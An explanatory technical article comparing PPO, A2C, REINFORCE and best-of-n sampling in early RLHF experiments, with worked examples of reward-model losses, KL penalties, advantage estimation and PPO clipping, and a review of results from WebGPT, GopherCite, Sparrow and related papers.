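# Why PPO underperformed simple baselines in early RLHF experiments

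## How do PPO, REINFORCE and best-of-n sampling use a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a model towards outputs that people prefer. Lambert (2025) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it emerged mainly to handle problems whose goal is hard to specify. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary, but most people can pick the better of two summaries. RLHF collects such choices and trains a network, called the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, which RLHF uses in place of human judgement to improve a language model. The language model being trained is called the policy because it acts as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs.

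Early RLHF experiments usually used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train the language model against the reward model. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) had developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Best-of-n sampling is a much simpler way to use the same reward model and needs no reinforcement learning. It draws many answers from the language model without training it further, then returns the one with the highest score. Between 2020 and 2022 several teams tried both methods, and in several of their comparisons PPO did no better than best-of-n.

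### From a prompt to a score

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts, one of which can illustrate the whole pipeline. In it, a twenty-year-old man writes that he has his first ever date tomorrow. He and a girl he met at a festival will cycle to the beach, and he is nervous and would like some tips. The model has to summarise the post in fewer than 48 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one.

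The team started with a language model trained to predict the next token in a large body of text, then fine-tuned it with supervised learning on summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. Many papers call the result the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model, and others call it the behaviour cloning (BC) model. For the beach post, it produced a passable summary that mentioned the poster's date with a girl he had met a few days earlier but left out that it was his first date.

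Next, a labeller reads a post with two candidate summaries and picks the better one. The team released 64,832 of these judgements. In an earlier OpenAI project, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). They asked labellers to choose the best of four options instead, which also meant that labellers judged more candidates for each prompt they read.

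To build the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues started from the supervised model and added a final layer that outputs one number. They then minimised a pairwise logistic loss,

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x$ is the post, $y_w$ the summary the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability, so the gap is the log-odds that a labeller prefers the higher-scored answer. A gap of zero means an even chance. A gap of 1 point means $\sigma(1)\approx 73\%$, 2 points mean about 88%, and 3 points about 95%.

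Suppose the reward model gives 1.4 to a summary that mentions the first date and 0.4 to one that omits it, which means it predicts a 73% chance that the labeller prefers the fuller summary. If the labeller chose the fuller summary, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$, and training widens the gap slightly. If the labeller chose the other, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the gap in the opposite direction nearly three times as strongly.

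This loss does not determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Pairwise data identify only differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, because labellers only compare answers to the same prompt. Teams therefore set the zero by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled theirs to a variance of 1, so one point in their system is one standard deviation and the 73% rule no longer applies.

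### What the optimiser maximises

With a score in hand, the obvious goal is a policy whose answers score as highly as possible on average. Pursued without limit, that goal drives the policy towards text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the score may mean very little. The standard objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

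The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each answer sampled from the trained policy, we divide the policy's probability of giving that answer by the starting model's probability and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, in nats.

Take a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B. The starting model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is

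$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.37 \text{ nats}.$$

A policy that always answered A would sit at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. An unchanged policy sits at zero.

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how many reward points are subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the original model. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution of the objective: the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the original model gives them equal probability, and A scores 1 point higher. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the best policy favours A by $e^2$ to 1, a probability of 88%. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model at OpenAI to search the web and answer questions with references, and set $\beta$ to 0.02. With that value, one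 extra reward point offsets the penalty for 50 nats, and the best policy in the two-answer example would be almost certain to give A. The penalty alone was a weak constraint, and the team relied partly on stopping the training early.

For real text nobody can compute the exact solution, since the rescaling involves a sum over every possible answer. Practical methods work from samples. The usual device is to fold the penalty into the reward of each sampled answer:

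$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the penalty splits into one term per token. The reward model scores only the complete answer, so its score comes at the end.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid and to discourage it from collapsing onto a few outputs. In their style tasks, the penalty also helped define the goal. Labellers judged only style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent by holding the policy close to the starting model. The researchers also found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, so for some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a target.

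### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling, the simplest way to use the reward model, doesn't change any weights. It draws $n$ answers to the prompt from the starting model, scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. For the beach post with $n=64$, it generates and scores 64 summaries, then shows the reader the top-scoring one.

Nakano and colleagues used 4, 16 or 64 answers and called best-of-n sampling "rejection sampling". Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) called it "reranking" in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, which describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answers questions and supports its claims with quotations. Lambert has since used "rejection sampling" for a different method, which also fine-tunes the policy on the winning samples.

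Best-of-n sampling is hard to beat because drawing more answers quickly raises the chance of getting one that the reward model scores highly. The chance of drawing at least one answer that the reward model would rank in the top 5% of the starting model's outputs is 5% with one draw, 19% with 4, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. Best-of-n also doesn't train the starting model further, so there is no learning rate to set and no training run that can fail.

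Best-of-n sampling can only find answers that the starting model already produces reasonably often, and it favors answers that the reward model overrates. Every query requires $n$ generations. Choosing the highest-scoring answer also shifts the distribution of returned answers, so best-of-n has a KL divergence from the starting model even though the parameters don't change.

### REINFORCE and the baseline

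Reinforcement learning tries to build the improvement into the weights, so that a single draw is good. REINFORCE is the basic algorithm. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, credit it to Ronald Williams's work of 1992. Sample an answer, score it, and move the parameters $\theta$ so as to make that answer more likely, by an amount proportional to its reward:

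$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

The quantity $b$ is the baseline, and it must not depend on the answer it is subtracted from. With $b=0$ the formula still points the right way on average. A baseline does not change that average, because probabilities always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b\sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

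Subtracting a baseline from the reward can make the updates less noisy. Suppose the policy chooses between a good summary with reward 11 and a worse one with reward 10, each with probability 0.5, and a single parameter sets the log-odds between them. The gradient of the log-probability is then $+0.5$ for the good summary and $-0.5$ for the worse one. Without a baseline, sampling the good summary gives an update of $+5.5$ and sampling the worse one gives $-5$. The average is the correct 0.25, but each update is about twenty times too large and half of them point the wrong way. With a baseline of 10.5, every sample gives the correct update, because $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ for the good summary and $(-0.5)\times(-0.5)=0.25$ for the worse one.

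The example applies directly to RLHF because the reward model's zero is arbitrary, although real problems have more than two answers and no baseline removes all the noise. Rewards of 11 and 10 carry the same information as 0.5 and −0.5, but without a baseline they produce very different updates. A good baseline should track the policy's average reward on the given prompt. One way to estimate this with little compute is to average the rewards of other answers sampled for the same prompt (the leave-one-out estimator). PPO and its relatives train a network to estimate it.

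### Value functions, A2C and GAE

While the reward model scores finished answers, PPO's value function, or critic, takes an unfinished one, such as the first ten tokens of a summary, and predicts how much reward is still to come if the current policy completes it. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the usual method, which starts the value function from the reward model's weights and trains it by squared error against the rewards that followed. Stiennon and colleagues had also started from the reward model, and they kept the value function's parameters entirely separate from the policy's because its updates could otherwise partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training.

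Subtracting the predicted value from the observed outcome gives an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better a token turned out than the policy's average behaviour at that point. This lets credit differ from token to token, whereas plain REINFORCE with one baseline per prompt gives every token of the beach summary the same weight, whether it introduced the first date or was a comma.

Actor-critic methods pair a policy (the actor) with a value function (the critic). Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a simple one that samples with the current policy, estimates advantages, takes a gradient step weighted by them, and then draws new samples. It is the synchronous version of an algorithm that Mnih and colleagues designed for many parallel workers, in which the policy and value function shared all but the output layers. Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite with A2C, so its results are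 evidence about reinforcement learning against a reward model, not PPO in particular. They also added the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term instead of subtracting it from the reward.

How far should the advantage estimate trust the critic? Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, put that choice on a dial. Write $V(s_t)$ for the predicted value before token $t$ and $r_t$ for any reward received at that token. The one-step surprise is

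$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

and generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the present surprise and all later ones with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ is usually 1 for language models, which leaves $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, as the parameter to tune. In an example that ignores the KL penalty, a three-token answer receives a score of 1.0 at the end. The critic predicts 0.2 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.5 before the third.

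| Token | Predicted value before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.10 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At $\lambda=0$, the second token's advantage is negative because the critic's forecast dropped from 0.6 to 0.5 after it, so training would make the token less likely. At $\lambda=1$, its advantage is 0.4, the final score minus the earlier forecast of 0.6, so training would make it more likely. The low setting gives the better estimate if the critic is accurate, because it removes the randomness of later tokens, but it builds any errors in the critic's forecasts into every update.

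The choice of $\lambda$ trades bias against variance. With $\lambda=1$, the estimate is unbiased however poor the critic is. Lower values reduce noise but introduce bias from the critic's errors. Schulman and colleagues considered bias more harmful than variance in general. More samples average out noise, but training with a biased gradient can converge to a poor solution even with unlimited data. When $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, the method reduces to REINFORCE with a learned baseline for each token.

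Nakano and colleagues used $\lambda=0.95$, but they treated a whole completion, such as a search command or a chunk of an answer, as one time step. They applied the weighting by $\lambda$ across these completions, although the value function supplied a baseline for each token.

### PPO

A2C uses each batch of samples for one update and then discards it. Generating text with a large model is slow, so reusing a batch would save time. But after the first update, the samples come from an older version of the policy, and Schulman and colleagues observed that repeated steps on the same data often led to destructively large changes. PPO makes those extra steps safer. One round of PPO on a language model goes as follows.

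1. Sample a batch of answers with the current policy, now labelled $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and record the probability of every token.
2. Score each finished answer with the reward model and charge each token its share of the KL penalty.
3. Compute an advantage $\hat A_t$ for every token with the value function and GAE.
4. Split the batch into minibatches and take a gradient step on each, possibly going through the whole batch several times. Update the value function along the way.
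5. Discard the batch and return to the first step with the new policy.

The safety device sits in the fourth step. For each token PPO forms the ratio of its probability under the policy now to its probability when sampled, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, and maximises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\;\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

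The clip function replaces any ratio above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$, and any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$. A common choice is $\epsilon=0.2$.

Suppose the word "first" had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it, and its advantage is +2. After a few minibatch steps, its probability has risen to 0.115. The ratio of new to old probability is 1.15, which is below the clipping limit of 1.2, so the objective for this token is $1.15\times 2=2.3$ and still grows if the probability rises further. A few steps later, the probability is 0.13 and the ratio is 1.3. The unclipped term is 2.6, the clipped term is $1.2\times 2=2.4$, and the objective uses the smaller value, 2.4. The clipped term doesn't depend on the parameters, so the token's gradient is zero once its probability exceeds 0.12.

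With an advantage of −2, clipping stops the push to lower the token's probability once it reaches 0.08. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when a bad token has become more likely, perhaps because updates for other tokens raised its probability. At a ratio of 1.3, the unclipped term is −2.6 and the clipped term is −2.4. The minimum is −2.6, which depends on the parameters, so the gradient still pushes the token's probability down.

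Clipping only loosely limits how far a token's probability can move. A token outside the clipping band stops contributing to the gradient, but updates driven by other tokens can still push its probability further out. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes the clip as an approximation to a trust region, which is a hard limit on how far one update may move the policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) notes that clipping also biases the gradient estimate, because it discards some gradients and keeps others.

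Clipping was worth its drawbacks on the problems PPO was built for. Schulman and colleagues trained small networks on seven simulated robotics tasks and scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same procedure with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, worse than random, because of a very poor result on one task. These networks had two hidden layers of 64 units and started from random weights, whereas RLHF starts from a much larger pretrained language model that already writes fluent English.

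On the first gradient step of each round, every ratio equals 1, so PPO clips no tokens and its gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient with the same advantages. Clipping can only affect later steps on the same batch. Ziegler and colleagues went through each batch four times, taking one step per pass. Nakano and colleagues made a single pass in 128 minibatches, and clipping affected around 1–2% of tokens.

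PPO for language models has two separate restraints. The clip compares the policy with its version from the start of the current round. That reference is updated every round, so many small changes can add up to a change of any size. Total drift is limited only by the KL penalty, which compares the policy with the fixed starting model, or by stopping training.

### What each method keeps in memory

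| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | To answer one prompt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | none | starting model, reward model | n samples and n scores |
| REINFORCE | policy | starting model, reward model | one sample |
| A2C | policy, value function (may share layers) | starting model, reward model | one sample |
| PPO | policy, value function | starting model, reward model | one sample |

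PPO records the old policy's token probabilities, so it does not need to keep the old policy as a fifth network. The other four still take a lot of memory. In Stiennon and colleagues' larger setup, the policy, value function, reward model and starting model had 6.7 billion parameters each, or nearly 27 billion in total. Half of those parameters were being trained, and each trained parameter also needs memory for its gradient and the optimiser's running averages. A smaller reward model reduces the memory needed. Menick and colleagues, for example, used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score answers from a 280-billion-parameter policy.

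Best-of-n sampling can also be applied to a policy trained with reinforcement learning, for example by drawing 64 answers from it and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. Nakano and colleagues and Menick and colleagues both tested this combination. A claim that reinforcement learning helped is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies how many answers were drawn from each model. One sample from the trained policy may beat one sample from the starting model but lose to the best of 64 from the starting model, and the gain may shrink or vanish when both models get 64 draws.

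## What did the experiments of 2020 to 2022 find?

In all of these experiments, people rated the policy trained with reinforcement learning above the supervised model it started from when each model gave one answer per prompt. The disappointing results came from comparisons in which the supervised model used best-of-n sampling with up to 64 answers.

### One answer from each model

Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to compare each model's summary of a Reddit post with the one written by the person who posted it. Each model generated one summary per post by choosing the most likely token at each step, which had worked better than more random sampling. Labellers preferred the summary from a PPO policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human one 61% of the time. They preferred the summary from a supervised model ten times larger to the human one 43% of the time. Labellers also graded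 summaries from 1 to 7. They gave a 7 to 45% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter PPO policy, 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size, and 23% of the human-written ones.

The gain carried over to news articles, although the policy was trained only on Reddit posts. On news articles, the larger PPO policy averaged 5.25 out of 7 for overall quality, while its supervised counterpart averaged 4.41.

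Some of this improvement came from length, because PPO learned to write summaries close to the 48-token limit, and longer summaries cover more of the post. The team used a regression to estimate what labellers would have preferred at equal length. With this adjustment, the PPO policies' win rate against the human summaries fell by about 5 points, but the larger policy still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of the gap between PPO and supervised learning at 6.7 billion parameters. Training the larger policy with PPO took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days.

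*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended the approach from summaries to general instructions. It introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 fine-tuned with RLHF. Labellers found InstructGPT's outputs more appropriate than GPT-3's and more reliable at following explicit constraints. The two models have the same architecture and differ only in the training on human data, so these results are good evidence that such training helps. The comparison doesn't test whether PPO was a better way to use the reward model than best-of-n sampling.

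The evidence on that question starts with WebGPT, whose task was much longer than writing a summary. Nakano and colleagues took most of their questions, such as why society decided that certain words were "bad", from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model worked in a text-only web browser. At each step it read the question, part of the current page and a short record of its past actions, then issued one command, such as searching with Bing, following a link, scrolling, finding text in the page or quoting a passage. After at most 100 actions, it wrote an answer based on the passages it had quoted.

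One sample in this experiment is a whole browsing session followed by an answer. People recorded about 6,000 demonstrations in the same browser to train the starting model. About 16,000 comparisons between answers trained the reward model. When each model had one session, labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter PPO policy's answer to that of its carefully tuned starting model 58% of the time.

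GopherCite had a simpler search step, passing the user's question straight to Google Search and reading the resulting pages before answering with a supporting quotation. Menick and colleagues showed each answer to three raters, who judged whether it was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. An answer passed if most raters accepted it on both counts. One test set had 115 short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and the other had 121 questions from ELI5.

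With one answer per question, the supervised model gave passing answers to 50.4% of the Natural Questions set, and the policy trained with A2C to 60.9%. On ELI5 the rates were 36.4% and 46.3%. Each gain amounts to 12 questions. Neither is quite large enough on its own to rule out chance at the 90% level, but the combined gain is about 10 points, with a 90% interval from roughly 3 to 18. This interval treats the two models' results as independent. Both models answered the same questions, so comparing their results question by question would probably narrow it.

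### One answer against the best of 64

Best-of-n sampling improved WebGPT more than PPO did. Labellers preferred the best of 64 answers from the 175-billion-parameter starting model to a single answer from that model 68% of the time. They preferred the PPO model's answer to a single answer from the same starting model 58% of the time, so the two figures roughly indicate how the methods would compare directly.

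To get there, convert each win rate to log-odds, the scale on which the reward model scores answers:

$$\ln\frac{0.68}{0.32}\approx 0.75, \qquad \ln\frac{0.58}{0.42}\approx 0.32.$$

Best-of-64 leads PPO by 0.43 on this scale, so labellers would prefer the best-of-64 answer to a single PPO answer about 61% of the time ($\sigma(0.43)\approx 61\%$).

The estimate assumes that each method has one overall quality score and that the gap between two scores determines the odds, but real preferences can violate this assumption. For example, best-of-64 might beat the starting model on accuracy while PPO beats it on clarity, and labellers might weigh those qualities differently when comparing best-of-64 with PPO directly. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) warned about this problem in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* when they placed their own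 models on a single scale. The estimate is also subject to sampling error. The error bars in Nakano and colleagues' charts show one standard error, which gives only about a 68% confidence interval.

Nakano and colleagues suggested four reasons why best-of-64 did better, all of them hypotheses that they did not test:

1. Making many attempts may help simply because it uses more computation at the time of answering.
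2. The web is unpredictable, so a model with 64 sessions can visit many more sites, and the reward model can judge what it found with hindsight.
3. The reward model learned mostly from answers produced by the starting model and by best-of-n sampling, which may have left it easier for PPO to over-optimise.
4. PPO needs hyperparameter tuning, while best-of-n sampling does not.

GopherCite's pass rates directly show the same advantage for best-of-64. On Natural Questions, the best of 64 answers from the supervised model passed 80.0% of the time, against 60.9% for a single answer from the A2C policy. The lead was 19 points, or 22 questions out of 115, with a 90% margin of error of about 10 points either way. On ELI5, the pass rates were 57.9% and 46.3%, a lead of 14 questions out of 121, which is only just larger than the margin of error.

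A fairer test of the two methods might compare the quality of their text at the same reward-model score. Stiennon and colleagues made this kind of comparison by varying the number of summaries sampled in best-of-n, up to 2,048 in their study of the method, and the strength of the KL penalty in PPO. At the same average score, labellers judged the two methods' summaries to be of similar quality, although PPO had moved further from the starting model. The team mentioned this result in an appendix without showing the data, sample size or error bars.

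If the result holds, a one-point gain in reward from PPO improved the output for readers about as much as a one-point gain from selection. PPO would then fall behind only where it reached a lower score. This seems to conflict with the third WebGPT hypothesis, which implies that a gain from PPO should improve the output less. However, the two reward models had different training data. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers compared summaries from several sources, including the policy the team was training at the time, so their reward model had more chance to learn to recognize that policy's mistakes.

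Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, found the most favourable result for a single PPO reply. Crowdworkers held conversations with two models at once and chose the better reply at every turn. They liked the 52-billion-parameter assistant better as the number of replies used in best-of-n sampling rose from 1 to 4, 16 and 64. The final PPO policies, which gave only one reply, seemed to do about as well as best-of-64 sampling or better.

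The comparison was very rough, as the team acknowledged. The best-of-n tests came from an earlier stage, with a different starting model, reward model and dataset. The final PPO policies also benefited from about five weeks of fresh feedback. Each week or so, crowdworkers compared replies from the newest policies, and the team used their choices to retrain the reward model. This added 22,000 comparisons involving PPO's own replies. The third WebGPT hypothesis would predict PPO's strong result, but PPO's better data could explain it just as well.

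### Best-of-n sampling from both models

In WebGPT, labellers slightly preferred the PPO model's answers to the supervised model's when each model gave one answer, but not when both used best-of-n sampling. Nakano and colleagues therefore left reinforcement learning out of their main system, which took the best of 64 answers from the supervised model. Labellers preferred this system's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time. PPO remained useful for anyone who could generate only a few answers per question.

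The GopherCite results were mixed. On Natural Questions, the best of 64 answers passed 80.0% of the time for the supervised model and 74.8% for the A2C policy, a difference of six questions out of 115. The 90% intervals overlap heavily, from 73.9% to 86.1% for the supervised model and from 68.1% to 81.5% for the A2C policy.

On ELI5, A2C scored higher than the supervised model, 66.9% to 57.9%, though these intervals overlap too. A2C's figure is for the best of only 16 answers, compared with the best of 64 for the supervised model. Menick and colleagues chose 16 because it gave the best results in their tests, which favors A2C a little, but A2C led on ELI5 at every number of answers they tried.

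The ELI5 lead looks smaller on a second measure. Raters compared each system's best-of-64 answers with popular Reddit answers to the same questions. They preferred the A2C policy's answer 42.9% of the time and the supervised model's 41.7%, each with a margin of error of 7.4 points. On Natural Questions, where the comparison was with the dataset's own answer and evidence, the supervised model again did better, by 49.5% to 44.1%. Menick and colleagues wrote that supervised fine-tuning beats reinforcement learning once both use best-of-n sampling, but their data support this only weakly, and only on Natural Questions.

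On Natural Questions, going from 1 answer to the best of 64 raised the number of questions answered correctly by 34 for the supervised model and only 16 for the A2C policy. That is a difference of about 16 percentage points, with a 90% margin of error of 14 points. On ELI5 the gains were almost equal, at 26 and 25 questions. Menick and colleagues suspected that A2C had made the policy's answers less diverse, which would leave less to choose from. They also pointed out that the A2C policy had trained on a higher proportion of ELI5 questions, which might explain why it did better there.

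Sparrow, a dialogue agent from DeepMind, is the clearest case of reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling working well together. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues built it from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and described it in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). One reward model predicted which reply people would prefer, and another predicted whether a reply broke any of a set of rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". At each turn, Sparrow generated four replies without searching the web and four based on search results, then showed the user the reply with the highest combined score from the two reward models.

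The team trained Sparrow with A2C and also tried V-MPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs more compute, but it brought no significant improvement. Raters compared each version's replies with those of two versions of Chinchilla guided only by a prompt. Raters also tried to make the models break specific rules. The A2C policy with best-of-8 sampling did best on both tests. Best-of-n sampling raised preference rates for the prompted, supervised and A2C models.

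A2C's advantage is much less clear in how well the models supported their claims. When the models offered evidence on a factual question, raters found 78% of 220 replies from the A2C policy plausible and supported, compared with 76% of 364 from the supervised model, both with best-of-8 sampling. Glaese and colleagues labelled their margins of 2.8 and 2.2 points as 90% intervals, but these match one standard error for samples of this size. True 90% margins would be about 1.6 times as wide, and a 2-point gap could easily arise by chance.

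The A2C policy also offered evidence less often, on 84% of the turns where raters thought it was needed, against 91% for the supervised model. Multiplying each of these rates by how often the model's answers were supported when it offered evidence gives the share of those turns on which it produced a supported answer, about 66% for A2C and 69% for the supervised model. The order reverses on this measure, though the gap is again too small to mean much.

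Sparrow's reinforcement learning, unlike WebGPT's, also trained the policy on conversations in which people or another language model tried to provoke bad behaviour. Glaese and colleagues found that including these conversations reduced rule-breaking. Part of Sparrow's success may therefore come from the conversations it was trained on rather than from the algorithm.

### The pattern to explain

The table sets the results side by side. "Start" means the model before reinforcement learning, and a dash marks a combination without a figure.

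| Experiment and algorithm | Measure | Start, one answer | RL, one answer | Start, best-of-n | RL, best-of-n | Sample and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, PPO | Preferred to human summary | 43% (ten times larger model) | 61% | Similar quality to PPO at equal reward | – | Charts show one standard error; no data for best-of-n against PPO |
| Nakano and colleagues, PPO | Preferred to one answer from start | 50% by definition | 58% | 68% (n = 64) | Little better than start with best-of-n | Charts show one standard error |
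| Menick and colleagues, A2C, Natural Questions | Plausible and supported | 50.4% | 60.9% | 80.0% (n = 64) | 74.8% (n = 64) | 115 questions; 90% margins of 6.1 to 7.7 points |
| Menick and colleagues, A2C, ELI5 | Plausible and supported | 36.4% | 46.3% | 57.9% (n = 64) | 66.9% (n = 16) | 121 questions; 90% margins of 7.0 to 7.5 points |
| Glaese and colleagues, A2C | Plausible and supported, when evidence given | 57% | 68% (n = 2) | 76% (n = 8) | 78% (n = 8) | 220 to 364 replies; standard errors of 2.2 to 2.9 points |
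| Bai and colleagues, PPO | Crowdworker preference | Below best-of-4 | About equal to start's best-of-64, or better | Rises with n up to 64 | – | Rough comparison; different data and models |

In WebGPT and GopherCite, choosing the best of 64 answers from the starting model improved quality more than reinforcement learning improved a single answer. When the best answer was chosen from many for both models, the policy trained with reinforcement learning did no better than the starting model in WebGPT and on GopherCite's factual questions. This second finding is less consistent than the first, since policies trained with A2C kept a lead on GopherCite's ELI5 questions and in Sparrow's preference tests.

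PPO's own machinery can't be the whole explanation for either finding, because GopherCite showed both with A2C.

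## How much came from drawing many answers, and why did RL add so little to it?

Best-of-64 sampling generates 64 answers for every one that a trained policy writes, so WebGPT's main comparison, 68% against 58%, compared methods that used very different amounts of computation. Nakano and colleagues listed the extra computation first among their possible explanations. They also gave two reasons why PPO added so little once both models used best-of-n sampling. PPO and best-of-n sampling both optimise against the same reward model, which is easy to over-optimise, and reinforcement learning (RL) lowers the policy's entropy, the spread of its outputs. When entropy is low, repeated samples are nearly alike, so choosing among 64 of them gains little.

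### What 64 draws are worth

Suppose the reward model's scores for answers to one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The expected best of $n$ draws is $m + e_n s$, where $e_n$ depends only on $n$ and equals 2.34 for 64 draws. Now suppose RL raises the mean by $0.5s$ and cuts the spread by a fifth, to $0.8s$. The expected best of 64 becomes

$$m + 0.5s + 2.34\times 0.8s \approx m + 2.37s.$$

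That is almost exactly what the starting model reached, even though a single answer has improved by half a standard deviation.

| Answers drawn | Expected best score, starting model | Expected best score after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | m | m + 0.50s |
| 4 | m + 1.03s | m + 1.32s |
| 16 | m + 1.77s | m + 1.91s |
| 64 | m + 2.34s | m + 2.37s |
| 1,024 | m + 3.25s | m + 3.10s |

With enough draws the RL policy falls behind, because the lost spread counts for more as $n$ grows and the higher mean doesn't.

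WebGPT can be placed roughly in this table using its human preference results. In log-odds, best-of-64 gained 0.75 over a single answer from the starting model, and PPO gained 0.32. If the best-of-64 gain corresponds to 2.34 standard deviations of answer quality, one standard deviation equals 0.32 in log-odds, so PPO raised average quality by about one standard deviation, roughly as much as best-of-4 sampling would have.

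For a gain of that size to disappear at 64 draws, the spread would have to fall by about 43%, twice the cut in the example. If it fell by only a fifth, PPO would still be about half a standard deviation ahead, and labellers would prefer its answers about 54% of the time. A small human evaluation could easily miss an advantage that small. So WebGPT's result fits either a severe loss of diversity or a moderate one plus some noise. The estimate also assumes that an extra point of reward improves the answer equally under either method, which is false if PPO exploited more of the reward model's errors.

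The normal model works badly for short factual questions, where an answer is either right or wrong. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly half the time, and training turns it into one that always gets 60 right and always misses the other 40. Its accuracy with one answer rises from 50% to 60%. But with a perfect reward model, best-of-64 would bring the original model close to 100% and leave the trained one at 60%.

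### What the extra draws cost

Nakano and colleagues also studied how best to use a fixed amount of computation on each question, trading model size against the number of answers. Some best-of-n sampling was generally worthwhile, but too much wasted computation. They settled on 4 answers from their 760-million-parameter model, 16 from the 13-billion-parameter model and 64 from the 175-billion-parameter model. If computation is proportional to parameters times answers, drawing 16 answers from the middle model takes only about 20% more than drawing one from the largest.

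Drawing 64 answers raised the reward score by 0.75 points. Doubling the policy's parameters raised it by roughly 0.09 points, although the trend was noisy. At that rate, a model 64 times larger would gain only about 0.54 points.

The reward model that picks the winning answers tends to score them too high, so the team scored them with a second reward model trained on separate data. Its predictions matched human preferences well for up to 64 answers. The team also saved computation by drawing one pool of answers and averaging the winner's score over every possible subset of $n$. With three answers in the pool and $n=2$, the top answer wins two of the three possible pairs and the middle one wins the third, so the estimate is two-thirds of the top answer's score plus one-third of the middle one's.

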